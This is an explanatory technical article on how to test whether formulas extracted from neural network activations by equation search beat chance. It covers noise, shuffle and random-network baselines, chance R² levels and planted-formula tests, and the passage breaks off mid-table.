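# Testing whether a formula found inside a neural network beats chance: random-network, shuffled-data and synthetic-noise baselines

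## Formulas fitted to network activations, and why a good fit is not enough

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned during training. A large network has billions of weights, and nobody can tell what it computes by reading them. Interpretability researchers look for descriptions that a person can follow, such as a short formula that predicts some quantity inside the network. They find these formulas by equation search (also called symbolic regression), an automated search for a short mathematical expression that fits the data well.

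An equation search returns a formula for any data, and the formula may fit fairly well even when there is no relation to find. A researcher who wants to claim a discovery therefore has to run the same search on data constructed to lack the claimed relation. This second search gives a null baseline, and the strength of the claim depends on how far the real fit exceeds it.

### Activations and targets

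A layer takes a list of numbers a, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each entry:

new list = σ(W a + b)

Each entry of the new list is one neuron's activation. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but activations change with the input, so 10,000 images give 10,000 activations for every neuron. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, a neuron has a separate activation for each token (a word or a piece of one).

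The target is the quantity that the formula has to predict. It is often one neuron's activation, but it can also be a projection, meaning a weighted sum of many activations. In *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026) studied a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from a collision, by whether they began with a quark or a gluon. They reduced the 64 activations of one layer to a few projections using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums that vary most across inputs. The leading projection closely tracked the number of particles in the jet. Other targets summarise a whole layer, such as the average size of its activations.

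A formula can also be fitted to a count across models of different sizes. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted "Rosetta neurons", which are neurons that have a close match in another, independently trained model. A power law in model size, c·x^α with α between about 0.5 and 0.7, fitted the count almost perfectly. But each data point is a pair of models rather than an input, so a curve has only as many points as there are models to pair, and many quantities that grow with size look close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. The good fit alone would have been weak evidence, so it matters that the same count in untrained networks gave few matches and no trend.

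### How an equation search works

The search represents every formula as an expression tree. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Regression Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) draws the tree for 1.4(x₁ + 9)/(2 + sin x₂), which has ten nodes. Division is at the top, with multiplication on one branch and addition on the other, and the tree ends in variables and constants.

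Before the search starts, the researcher chooses the operator set, the list of functions that may appear in a tree. The default set in SymTorch, a software package that Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) built for extracting formulas from networks, contains addition, multiplication, 1/x, sine and the exponential. The search cannot use a function outside the set unless it can build it from the others, which makes the formula much more complex. Vent and colleagues put the complexity of a sigmoid, a common S-shaped curve, at 19 units when built from elementary operations, so they added a similar curve, tanh, to the operator set.

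Complexity is the size of an expression, and a complexity figure is meaningful only if the reader knows how it was measured. PySR, the search program that both groups used, counts nodes, so 3x + a has complexity five because it contains three variables and constants and two operations. Users can make a node count for more than one. SymTorch counts a sine as three, which would raise Wetzel's example from 10 to 12. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) measures complexity in bits instead and gives about 13.6 bits for the kinetic-energy formula mv²/2.

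The number of possible trees grows exponentially with their size. Take seven variables, one adjustable constant and the four arithmetic operations, and allow exactly five operations per formula. There are 42 tree shapes, 4⁵ ways to choose the operations and 8⁶ ways to fill the ends, about 11 billion expressions in all, at a complexity of only 11. (Many of them are the same function written differently.) No program tries everything at larger sizes, so PySR uses a genetic algorithm, which Tan and colleagues summarise as follows:

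1. The program creates several separate populations of formulas.
2. Within a population it draws a small random subset, usually two formulas, and scores each on a mixture of accuracy and complexity. The better one usually wins.
3. It copies the winner and alters the copy by changing, adding or removing a node, or by swapping a branch with another good formula. It may then accept or reject the result.
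4. After a set number of these contests it simplifies expressions and tunes their constants to fit the data better.
5. From time to time formulas migrate between populations.

Counting tree shapes understates how flexible the search is, because the program also tunes the constants. An expression such as c₁/(x + c₂) describes a family of curves, and the program picks the one that fits the data.

The program outputs a list of formulas called the accuracy-complexity front, or Pareto front. For each level of complexity, it keeps the most accurate formula it has found, and drops any that a simpler one matches or beats in accuracy. Udrescu and colleagues ran the search on data relating kinetic energy to mass, velocity and the speed of light, and got a front of four formulas, including Einstein's exact expression and the simpler, less accurate mv²/2.

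Someone then has to choose from the front. By the rule that Tan and colleagues give for PySR, the winner is the formula with the largest drop in the logarithm of the loss (the error on the data) per unit of added complexity:

score = −log(loss of this formula / loss of the next simpler one) / (difference in complexity)

One of their fronts illustrates the rule. The data come from a network trained to predict how particles move under an inverse-square force, and the target is one component of the signal the network passes between two particles. m₂ is the mass of the second particle, r is the distance between the particles, and Δx and Δy are their separations along each axis. The table omits four low-complexity entries and most of the constants. The scores are calculated from the published losses.

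| Complexity | Form of the expression | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | 0.0888 | – |
| 10 | 1/(r(r + Δx)) | 0.0843 | 0.04 |
| 12 | Δx/r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | m₂Δx/r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | m₂(Δx + Δy)/r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

The rule selects the formula at complexity 18. This formula has the right form, since an inverse-square force along one axis is proportional to m₂Δx/r³ and the network's signal mixes the two axes. The loss barely changes at higher complexities. However, the margin over complexity 16 is small, and a slightly different sample could have changed the choice.

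### R² and held-out data

To compare a real search with a null baseline, a researcher needs a single number for the quality of the fit, the fit statistic. The usual one is R². If y is the target, ŷ the formula's prediction and ȳ the average of the target, then

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where both sums run over the data points. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction. An R² of 0 means that the formula does no better than guessing the average every time, and a formula that does worse than that has a negative R².

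A longer formula can nearly always raise R² on the data used in the search, because it has more parts that can fit chance patterns in the sample. Researchers therefore set some data aside before the search and compute R² on them afterwards. A formula that only fit chance patterns loses its advantage on these held-out data, and its R² can fall below zero.

Some alternatives to R² do not capture important differences in fit. Vent and colleagues also report AUC, which in their case is the probability that a formula scores a random quark jet above a random gluon jet. When they allowed only the particle count n as input, the crude formula 17.7/n and a much more elaborate one of complexity 9 both had an AUC of 0.839, although their losses were 0.029 and 0.00004 respectively. The AUCs match because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and both formulas decrease steadily as n grows.

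### What researchers have extracted

The table above shows the most convincing kind of case, in which the right answer is known beforehand. Tan and colleagues trained networks on four simulated forces and searched for formulas in two signal components per force. In networks pruned during training to carry only as many signals as the physics requires, the search found the correct form for all eight components, with small flaws in some. In the standard networks, it found the correct form for only four, even though those networks predicted the motion about as well. So a failed search does not show that a network failed to learn the law, since the law may be spread over many activations.

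Their language-model results are harder to interpret. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to add pairs of three-digit numbers, and ran the search on its answers. The correct formula, x₀ + x₁, appeared on the front, but the selection rule chose a longer one containing sin(x₁) and 1/(x₀ − 70.16). Tan and colleagues interpret the extra terms as systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. They may be right, but the model may also have made scattered mistakes that the search fitted using the available operators. Repeating the search with the same mistakes randomly reassigned to different sums would help to separate these explanations, but the paper does not include this test.

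They also replaced whole layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with formulas, this time with controls. Replacing one layer raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 0.444, while skipping the layer raised it by 0.565. The formula therefore did better than skipping the layer, but only modestly. A stricter control would replace the layer with its average output, which is roughly what a search on shuffled activations should return.

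For the jet classifier, Vent and colleagues found a formula of complexity 26 that uses five physical quantities and reaches an AUC of 0.874, the same as the small network that supplied the target. That network saw only seven summary quantities per jet, so the formula describes a stand-in for the original classifier, which scored 0.902. When they repeated the search, they got five algebraically different formulas, all with an AUC of 0.874. I would not call any of these a chance fit, but there are no grounds for choosing one over the other four as the equation inside the network.

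Wetzel had earlier developed a method for finding formulas in single neurons. A neuron may encode a simple quantity g in distorted form, as φ(g) for some invertible function φ, and a direct search then has to describe φ as well as g. Wetzel instead searches for a formula whose gradients point the same way as those of the neuron's activation. The activation's gradient (the direction of input change that raises it fastest) is parallel to the gradient of g whatever φ is. He developed the method for the output neuron of a classifier and argues that it extends to hidden neurons. Matching gradient directions is a looser test than matching the activations themselves. With a single input variable, a gradient can only point up or down, so every increasing formula matches every neuron whose activation increases with the input.

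### The best of very many

The search reports the best of a very large number of formulas, so its fit statistic can be high by chance. In the jet study, the program held 2,800 formulas at a time and evolved them through 5,000 iterations of 800 cycles each. If a single formula, fixed in advance, had a 1% chance of reaching some R² on pure noise, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent formulas would reach it is above 99.99%. The candidates in a real search are not independent, since most are small variations on one another. Nobody knows how many independent tries they amount to, so a simple calculation can't correct for the search. The practical way to learn what R² the search reaches by luck is to run it on data where a good fit can only come from luck.

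Held-out data reduce this problem but don't remove it. If the researcher uses the held-out scores to pick a formula from the Pareto front, or to decide which of 500 neurons to write about, those data have become part of the selection process too.

The worry has a well-known origin in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose signal significantly predicted the photographs' emotional content. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces the error to testing many locations without correcting for the number of tests (the multiple comparisons problem). It also warns of a harder case in neural networks, where an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a network with random weights.

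Three kinds of null baseline deal with different parts of this:

- In a synthetic-noise baseline the researcher replaces the target with generated random numbers, to learn how flexible the search is.
- In a shuffle baseline the researcher keeps the real values but permutes them so that inputs and targets no longer belong together, to learn whether the two have any association at all.
- With a null network the researcher keeps the architecture but replaces some or all of the learned weights with random ones, to learn whether training produced the relation.

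A formula can easily beat the noise and shuffle baselines without being evidence that the network learned anything. For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs, random weights and a ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero. Its activation is exactly max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). An equation search that includes "max" among its operators can recover that expression with an R² of 1 on held-out data, even though the network was never trained.

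## How good a fit chance alone produces

The R² that an equation search reaches on unrelated data depends mostly on the number of data points and less on the number of expressions the search compares. A short calculation estimates this R². It leaves out too much to replace a run on actual noise, but it is a quick way to identify which published fits deserve the most suspicion.

### The best of M unrelated expressions

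A single expression f(x), fixed before anyone looks at the data, will usually fit an unrelated target y slightly by chance. If the prediction is c₁f(x) + c₂, with the scale c₁ and offset c₂ fitted to the data, its R² equals r², the squared correlation between f(x) and y in the sample. With n data points, r is approximately normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so n·R² roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. That distribution has a mean of 1, so the expression gets an R² of about 1/n on average, or 0.005 with 200 data points.

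The probability that such a chi-squared number exceeds some large value t is roughly e^(−t/2), times a factor that changes slowly with t. Among M independent expressions, the expected number above t is therefore about M·e^(−t/2). This falls to one when t = 2 ln M, and dividing by n gives

R² of the best expression ≈ 2 ln M / n

The estimate of 2 ln M is slightly too high because it ignores a factor smaller than one. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, proved that for the best of M independent predictors, n·R² settles around 2 ln M − ln ln M. For a million expressions, that is 25.0 instead of 27.6.

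A more serious error appears when n is small. With 20 data points and a million expressions, 2 ln M / n is 1.38, but R² cannot exceed 1. The chi-squared approximation fails here, so the calculation needs the exact distribution of R². For independent Gaussian data, this is a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2, as *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) notes. Small samples make close chance fits likely for a geometric reason. Once their average is subtracted, the n target values define a direction in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and so do the n values of each expression. The correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. When n is small, the space has few dimensions, and a million random directions cover it so densely that one of them almost always lies close to the target.

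The table compares the estimate with exact values. Each exact value is the R² that an unrelated expression has a 1-in-M chance of exceeding, so the best of M independent expressions exceeds it in about 63% of searches.

| Data points n | 2 ln M / n, M = 1 million | Exact, M = 1,000 | Exact, M = 1 million | Exact, M = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
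| 50 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 1.38 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 2.76 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Over thousands of inputs, a formula can fit a single neuron only very weakly by chance. Even the best of a billion unrelated expressions would fall far short of an R² of 0.3 on 2,000 independent inputs.

Laws fitted across layers or model sizes are much more likely to fit well by chance, because they have only a handful of data points. The best of a million expressions will typically explain about three quarters of the variance of 20 random numbers, and nearly all of the variance of 10. Holding out data for testing doesn't help much when there are only 20 points to split.

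Good fits to noise become likely when a researcher searches many forms on a small sample. If the researcher commits to one form before seeing the data, M is 1, and a fit to ten points of noise exceeds an R² of 0.4 only about one time in 20. A power law in model size that someone predicted beforehand is therefore much better evidence than the same power law picked from a Pareto front.

### How many expressions the search really compares

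The raw number of expressions is too high a value for M, because many expressions are the same function in different notation. In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) generated every expression of one variable up to complexity 10, using adjustable constants, 1/x, the four arithmetic operations and powers. A naive count gives about 168 million lists of symbols, but only 5.2 million of these form valid expressions. Removing duplicates left 134,234 different functions.

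The estimate depends on M only through its logarithm, so large changes in M produce much smaller changes in the estimate. Reducing M by a factor of 1,250, from 168 million to 134,234, lowers 2 ln M only from 37.9 to 23.6. With 200 data points, the estimate falls from 0.19 to 0.12. A researcher who knows M only to within a factor of ten can still estimate roughly how good a fit chance would produce.

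The remaining functions are not independent either. Over positive inputs, x, x² and x³ all rise together, so if one happens to correlate with the noise, the others probably do too. The effective number of candidates is the number of independent expressions that would give the same chance level.

Geneticists have a similar problem when they test many neighbouring genetic markers, and they estimate an effective number of tests from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled* (2016) compares four such formulas on an example with 1,000 markers, each pair correlated at 0.1. Evaluating them gives effective numbers between about 900 and 995, and such differences have a negligible effect on the 2 ln M estimate. But the formulas need a fixed list of candidates with computable correlations. A genetic algorithm has no such list, because its choice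 of expressions to try next depends on how well the earlier ones fitted.

A better approach is to estimate the effective M from a search on noise. Suppose a search on 200 points of Gaussian noise typically reaches an R² of 0.17. The table shows that the best of a billion independent expressions would reach the same R², so the search's effective M at that sample size is a billion.

### Fitted constants

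The calculation gives each expression one scale and one offset, but real candidates often have more constants. If a fixed expression is a sum of k terms with fitted coefficients, then on noise n·R² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom, and the average R² is about k/n instead of 1/n.

When the search also chooses the terms, each added term raises the R² expected by chance much more. Fan and colleagues studied the best combination of s predictors out of p and showed that, for independent predictors, n·R² (where n is the number of data points) behaves like the sum of the s largest of p chi-squared variables. The second term adds nearly as much as the first because it too is chosen from many candidates.

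Fan and colleagues illustrate this with gene-expression data from 90 people, predicting the activity of one gene from 47,292 other measurements. A standard method, with its penalty set by cross-validation, selected 25 measurements, and the refitted prediction had a correlation of 0.92 with the target, an R² of 0.85. They then estimated how well the best selection from these measurements would fit an unrelated target. For two, three, four and five measurements, the typical chance correlations correspond to R² values of 0.31, 0.43, 0.53 and 0.61. For 23 measurements, the figure is 0.99. The fit with 25 measurements was therefore no better than chance, and only the selections of two or three measurements exceeded the level that chance reaches one time in ten. Cross-validation did not prevent this because it was used only to set the penalty, while the correlation of 0.92 was calculated on the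 same 90 people used to fit the model.

Constants inside a nonlinear function can be even more flexible. The function sin(θx) has only one constant, yet for almost any set of data points and any pattern of +1s and −1s, there is a very high frequency θ at which the sine comes close to that pattern. An optimiser would rarely find that frequency, so the danger is smaller in practice than in theory. It is still a reason to limit the size of constants, and to treat a fitted sine with many cycles between neighbouring data points as noise until it passes a held-out test.

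### Rademacher complexity

Learning theorists have a formal measure of how flexible a class of functions is, called Rademacher complexity. For each data point, toss a fair coin and record σᵢ = +1 or −1. Then find the function g in the class that matches these random signs best, and average the quality of the match over all possible coin tosses:

Rademacher complexity = average over σ of [ max over g of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

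Rademacher complexity amounts to a synthetic-noise baseline in which the noise is coin tosses and the search always finds the best-fitting function. A single fixed function has a complexity of 0 because, on average, it agrees with random signs as often as it disagrees. If the functions take values between −1 and 1 and can reproduce every pattern of signs, the complexity is 1, and a perfect fit to the data is no evidence of a real pattern.

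For M fixed functions with values in that range, the complexity is at most √(2 ln M / n). This is the square root of the earlier estimate, as expected, because the match with random signs resembles a correlation and R² is a squared correlation.

Nomura, Hamano and Ono (2026), in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*, extended the argument to expressions with fitted constants. They bound the gap between the error on the search data and the error on new data by a sum of terms, two of which matter here:

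- The cost of choosing a structure is proportional to √(ln T / n), where T is the number of expression trees that the size and depth limits allow.
- The cost of fitting constants is proportional to R·G·√(s/n), where s is the maximum size of the tree, R limits the size of the constants (it is unrelated to R²), and G measures how strongly the predictions react when a constant changes.

The number of trees grows exponentially with size, so ln T grows roughly in proportion to s. Both quantities therefore grow like √(s/n), and their squares like s/n. This suggests that on pure noise, R² should rise roughly linearly with complexity until it nears its maximum of 1. Limiting the depth of the trees slows the growth in their number only a little. By the formula that Nomura and colleagues use, each extra node multiplies the number of tree shapes by about 2.6 with a depth limit of 3, and by about 3.7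 with a limit of 10.

Not everyone agrees that the number of structures is the right thing to count. Kocabay, Akkuş and Yalçın (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Scientific Discovery*, derived a bound that depends on the depth of the tree and the steepness of the operators, not on the number of distinct trees. This is reasonable, because a million smooth and nearly identical curves are less flexible than a million unrelated ones. But their bound is very loose. With five two-input operators whose maximum steepness is 1, it grows by a factor of 14 for every level of depth, or about 2,800 from depth one to depth four. Nomura and colleagues leave the constants in their bound unspecified. These results show which design choices make a search more prone to chance fits, but neither gives an R² to compare with a measured one.

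### When held-out data become part of the search

The same calculation shows how much less held-out data protect against chance fits when the researcher also uses them to choose a formula. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) lists common ways to choose one, including looking for the complexity at which the held-out error starts to get worse. This is reasonable, but the chosen formula's held-out score is then the best of several.

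M is now the number of candidates the researcher chooses from. If a researcher searches for formulas in 500 neurons, gets 20 candidates for each, and reports the one with the highest R² on 200 validation inputs, M is 10,000. Even if none of the formulas had anything to do with its neuron, the highest R² could still reach about 0.07, though it would usually be lower because the constants were not fitted to the validation data. With 20 validation inputs, the same selection could produce an R² of around 0.6. The researcher can avoid this problem by testing the chosen formula on a third set of data, used only once and after every choice is final.

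### Running a synthetic-noise baseline

A noise run measures the chance level for the actual program, operators, inputs and sample size, including all the complications above. The procedure is as follows:

1. Keep the inputs, the sample size, the division into search and held-out data, and all search settings as they were in the real run. (A later section covers how to match the search budget.)
2. Replace the target with generated random numbers that have the same mean and variance, in the search data and the held-out data alike.
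3. Run the search and save the whole accuracy-complexity front. At each complexity, record the R² on the search data and on the held-out data.
4. Repeat with newly generated noise and a new random seed for the search.
5. For each complexity, plot the median R² of the noise runs and a high percentile, and draw the curve from the real target on the same axes.

Keeping the real inputs matters because their correlations affect how many different shapes the expressions can take. Fan and colleagues applied the same idea to linear predictors, keeping the measured predictors, replacing the target with standard normal random numbers, and recalculating the best correlation. They set a threshold that unrelated data should exceed 5% of the time. In simulations with 2,000 predictors and 400 data points, the average rates were between 3.8% and 4.7%.

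Recording the whole curve is better than recording one selected formula. On noise, the selection rule can pick a formula of complexity 5 in one run and 19 in the next. Comparing either with a real formula of complexity 11 would be unfair. Desmond points out that changing the definition of complexity changes which formulas are on the front, so the noise runs have to use the same definition as the real run.

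The held-out curve can be used to check the procedure. For independent noise, it should stay at or below zero at every complexity. If it rises above zero, either information leaked between the two parts of the data or the held-out scores influenced which formulas the program kept.

#### Which noise to draw

Independent Gaussian numbers are the usual starting point. They match the assumptions behind the table above, so they give a clean measurement of the effective M, but they are often too lenient a comparison for real activations.

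A neuron's activation may be zero on 99% of inputs and large on the rest. With 2,000 inputs, nearly all of the variance then comes from 20 points, and an expression such as 1/(x − c) can get a high R² by spiking near the largest of them. Fan and colleagues assume light tails in their theory and warn that the best chance correlation is sensitive to heavy-tailed data. Drawing the noise from the target's own distribution, for example by sampling its observed values with replacement, addresses this problem.

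Correlation over positions is a bigger problem. Neighbouring tokens in a text often have similar activations, and so do neighbouring layers, which means that 200 positions contain less information than 200 independent inputs. If the expression and the target have correlations φ₁ and φ₂ between one position and the next, and these fade steadily with distance, a standard approximation for the effective sample size is

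effective n ≈ n(1 − φ₁φ₂)/(1 + φ₁φ₂)

With both correlations at 0.9, 200 positions are equivalent to about 21 independent points. The chance level for a million expressions then rises from about 0.11 to more than 0.7, and a baseline of independent noise would show none of this increase. Noise has the right correlation if each value is φ₂ times the previous one plus √(1 − φ₂²) times a new standard normal number. Replacing the smallest value in this series with the smallest observed target value, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on, matches the distribution as well. This step reuses the real values and is close to a shuffle that preserves correlation over positions, which the next section covers.

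Running all three kinds is a good idea when resources allow. If the chance level differs sharply between independent and correlated noise, the data contain fewer independent points than the total count suggests, which also affects every other baseline.

#### How many runs

For Gaussian noise and a large number M of independent expressions, the limiting distribution that Fan and colleagues derive implies that n·R² varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 2.6. When M is a million, n·R² is typically about 25, so one run gives the chance level to within about 10%, and the average of 20 runs gives it to within about 2%. A genetic algorithm adds more variation because it doesn't always find the best expression.

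Estimating the upper tail of the noise results takes more runs than estimating the typical value. With 200 data points and a million expressions, a typical noise run reaches an R² just under 0.12, and one run in 20 exceeds about 0.14. Twenty runs would therefore produce only about one result above that level. Twenty are enough if the R² on the real data is 0.6, but if it is 0.15, the researcher should use a hundred or more, especially to quote a p-value.

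### Planted formulas

Noise runs show how often the search finds a formula where none exists. To test whether it also misses relations that do exist, a researcher can compute a target from the real inputs using a known formula about as complex as the claimed one, add noise at several levels, and run the same search.

The test is necessary even when the data contain no noise. Desmond describes a trial in which six search programs received 100,000 exact data points from the standard normal curve, a function of one variable that needs a complexity of only 7. Four of the six, including PySR, returned only approximations. A fifth found the exact formula, but in an unnecessarily long form. The sixth, which tries every expression up to a complexity limit, is Desmond's own method, so the choice of example may favour it. Still, a researcher who had only the four unsuccessful programs would have had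 no sign that an exact formula existed.

The noise level is easiest to interpret as a share q of the target's total variance, because the true formula then has an R² of 1 − q on the noisy data. *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression* (2026) uses shares of 0.025 and 0.1, with 100 or 200 data points, so its true formulas have R² values of 0.975 and 0.9. Other benchmarks measure noise against the root mean square of the target, which makes low levels look higher than they are. *AI Feynman* (2019), which describes the predecessor of the program discussed earlier, started with noise at one millionth of the root mean square and raised it tenfold at a time until the search failed. The program still recovered almost half of the equations at a level of 0.01, which corresponds to an R² of 0.9999 for a target that averages zero.

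These tests are much easier than most interpretability problems. A network computes its activations without random error, so the noise in a planted test stands for everything else the neuron responds to. Those other responses can easily account for half of the variance. Someone who reports a formula with an R² of 0.5 should plant formulas at q = 0.5.

Error-driven searches have done poorly at higher noise. In *Bayesian symbolic regression*, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025) planted the straight line y = −2.3 + 4.1x, with 10, 100 or 1,000 points and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, 0.5, 5 or 50. PySR with default settings found the line when the noise was low and badly overfitted when it was high. Their own Bayesian method returned formulas that were too simple at high noise. *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026) reports worse results for PySR, with a recovery rate that drops towards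 0% at noise levels of no more than 0.1 times the root mean square. That paper proposes a competing method, and recovery rates depend heavily on settings and on what counts as recovery, so I would not take its figure as PySR's general performance. A researcher needs the recovery rate for their own inputs and settings.

Recovery has two common definitions, and both have problems. The first requires the formula found to be algebraically identical to the planted one. *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression* abandoned this test because algebra software often failed to recognise equivalent expressions. It uses the second definition, which counts a success when the formula has an R² above 0.99 on noise-free test data. This can accept the wrong formula, since a straight line has an R² of 0.998 when the planted formula is sin x and the inputs lie between −1 and 1. The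 numerical test is therefore safer with inputs from a wider range than the search used, and someone should read the formulas that pass.

It also helps to record whether the true formula appeared anywhere in the output, separately from whether the selection rule chose it. *Efficient Generator of Mathematical Expressions for Symbolic Regression* (2023) ranks all generated expressions by their error on noisy data and finds that the true one ranks lower as the noise increases, because more wrong expressions overfit. A true formula ranked tenth suggests a problem with selection, while one that never appears suggests that the search was too short or lacked the right operators.

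*Symbolic Physics Learner* (2022) is a useful model for the layout of the experiment. It plants the cubic 0.3x³ + 0.5x² + 2x, tests 16 combinations of noise level and sample size, and reports the recovery rate over 100 independent trials of each. A smaller grid with 20 trials per combination would be enough to find roughly where recovery fails.

### When no method can recover the formula

*Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues, 2023) showed that above a certain noise level, no method can identify the true formula from the data alone, so some failures are due to noise rather than the search program.

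They generated datasets of 25 to 400 points from two known formulas, each with two input variables drawn uniformly between −2 and 2, and added Gaussian noise. For each dataset, they sampled many candidate formulas and calculated each one's description length, which is the amount of information needed to write down the formula and then the data with its help. Description length therefore increases with both the formula's complexity and its error. If another formula had a shorter description length than the true one, they called the true formula unlearnable from that dataset, since nothing in the data would justify preferring it.

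For the first formula, the study examined 40 datasets of 100 points at each noise level. The true formula always won when the noise was low. Other formulas began to win on some datasets when the noise's standard deviation reached about 0.6, and they won on nearly all datasets when it was above 2. At about 3 and above, most of the sampled formulas were trivial, such as a constant.

Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues also derived an upper limit for the noise at which this transition happens, by asking when a constant becomes a shorter description than the true formula. Converted into the R² that the true formula has on the noisy data, the limit becomes

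R² at the transition ≈ (2Δ + (k − 1) ln n) / n

where k is the number of constants in the true formula, and Δ measures how much less plausible it was than a constant before anyone saw the data. If M formulas share the prior probability equally and a constant has most of the rest, Δ is about ln M, and the first term becomes 2 ln M / n. So a real formula becomes unrecoverable at about the R² that the best of M wrong formulas would reach by chance, plus an allowance for its constants.

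For example, for a formula with three constants and Δ = 15, the unapproximated limit gives an R² of about 0.32 with 100 data points and about 0.10 with 400. Below those values, more computing time won't help, but more data will, because the tolerable noise grows without limit as n increases. The true formula can also score worse than another formula at a higher R², since the calculation compares it only with the constant. Close to the transition, Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues found several other formulas that beat both the true one and the constant.

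Here, "no method" means no method that uses only the data. Someone who already has reason to expect a particular formula, for instance from the network's architecture, starts with a smaller Δ and can recognise the formula through more noise.

Researchers can't tell from prediction error which side of the transition a dataset is on. In the experiments, the selected formulas were correct far below the transition and trivial far above it, but in both cases they predicted new data about as well as the noise allowed. So a researcher whose formula predicts held-out activations as well as any formula could may still have no grounds for saying the network computes it.

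## Choosing what to shuffle

A shuffle baseline rearranges the numbers from a real network instead of generating noise that imitates them. Each kind of shuffle breaks some relations in the data and leaves others intact. If a formula fits the real data better than the shuffled data, that is evidence only for the relations that the shuffle broke.

### Permuting single data points

The simplest shuffle permutes the target. Suppose the target is one neuron's activation on 10,000 tokens, and the inputs are each token's position in the text and how common the word is. After the shuffle, each token keeps its own position and frequency but gets another token's activation. The activations keep their distribution, including any rare large values, and the inputs keep their relations to one another, but the shuffle breaks any link between the two. Beating this baseline shows that the inputs and the activation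 are associated, but not that the association has the form of the formula. If the activation rises with position, a logarithm, a square root and a straight line could all beat the baseline easily.

With only one target, permuting whole input rows has the same effect as permuting the target values, because only the pairing matters. With several targets, permuting the input rows is better than permuting each target separately. Suppose a researcher searches 64 activations in one layer and reports the best fit. Activations in one layer tend to be correlated, so the search amounts to fewer than 64 independent tries. Permuting whole input rows keeps those correlations, so the best of 64 fits to the shuffled data is a fair comparison. Permuting each target separately would remove the correlations and make the chance baseline too high.

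Permuting each input variable separately also breaks the relations among the inputs. This creates impossible data points, such as the 900th token of a 100-token text, and changes how flexible the search is. Two inputs that are nearly equal in the real data act as roughly one variable, but after separate shuffles they act as two. Beating the fits to shuffled data still shows an association with the target, but those fits no longer measure the chance level for the real inputs. Permuting whole rows of inputs avoids this problem because it keeps the relations among them intact.

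Permuting one variable and leaving the rest in place can show whether that variable helps the search. If the search does better with the real x₃ than with a shuffled x₃, then x₃ helps. But it may help only because it stands in for a complicated function of x₁, and shuffling x₃ breaks its link to x₁ too.

### Exchangeability

All of these shuffles assume that the data points are exchangeable. *Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates* (2016) formally defines this to mean that, if the null hypothesis is true, the list of target values has the same joint distribution in any order. The real data are then one more random arrangement, so if a researcher runs the search on 19 shuffled datasets, the real fit has a 1-in-20 chance of ranking first by luck, whatever the shape of the distribution.

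Consecutive tokens are usually not exchangeable, unlike independent draws from one distribution. *Priors in Time* (2025) examined two pretrained language models and found that activations at different positions in a text were correlated, that the context explained most of their variance, and that the pattern of correlation changed along the text. Permuting single tokens makes such a series jump around in a way the real one never does. *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series* (2024) notes that without exchangeability, a permutation test can reject its null hypothesis even when the regression coefficient being tested is zero.

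Any grouped data can have this problem. *How to predict creativity ratings from written narratives* (Passaro, Haim and Stella, 2026) predicted human ratings of 1,029 short stories from features of the text, and built a baseline by permuting the features but not the ratings. The stories came from 153 people who wrote seven each, with a few stories excluded. The random cross-validation split puts stories by the same person in both the training and the test data, so if some people write in a recognisable way and consistently get high ratings, a model can gain accuracy by recognising the writer. Permuting the features freely across writers removes that advantage from the baseline, so beating the baseline would not show that the features predict ratings for a new writer.

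### How correlation shrinks the sample

Take 10,000 tokens from 50 documents of 200 tokens each. Each document has its own average activation, and these averages account for half of the target's variance, so any two tokens in one document have a correlation of ρ_y = 0.5. The predictions of some formula have the same structure, with ρ_x = 0.5, but have nothing to do with the target. With m tokens per document, the variance of the sample correlation between the two is (1 + (m − 1)ρ_xρ_y)/n, where independent tokens would give 1/n. So

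effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ_xρ_y) = 10,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.25) ≈ 197

The table shows how the effective sample size falls as the correlation rises, and gives the approximate R² that the best of a million unrelated expressions would reach.

| Correlation within documents, both sides | Effective n | Chance R², one million expressions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 3,344 | 0.007 |
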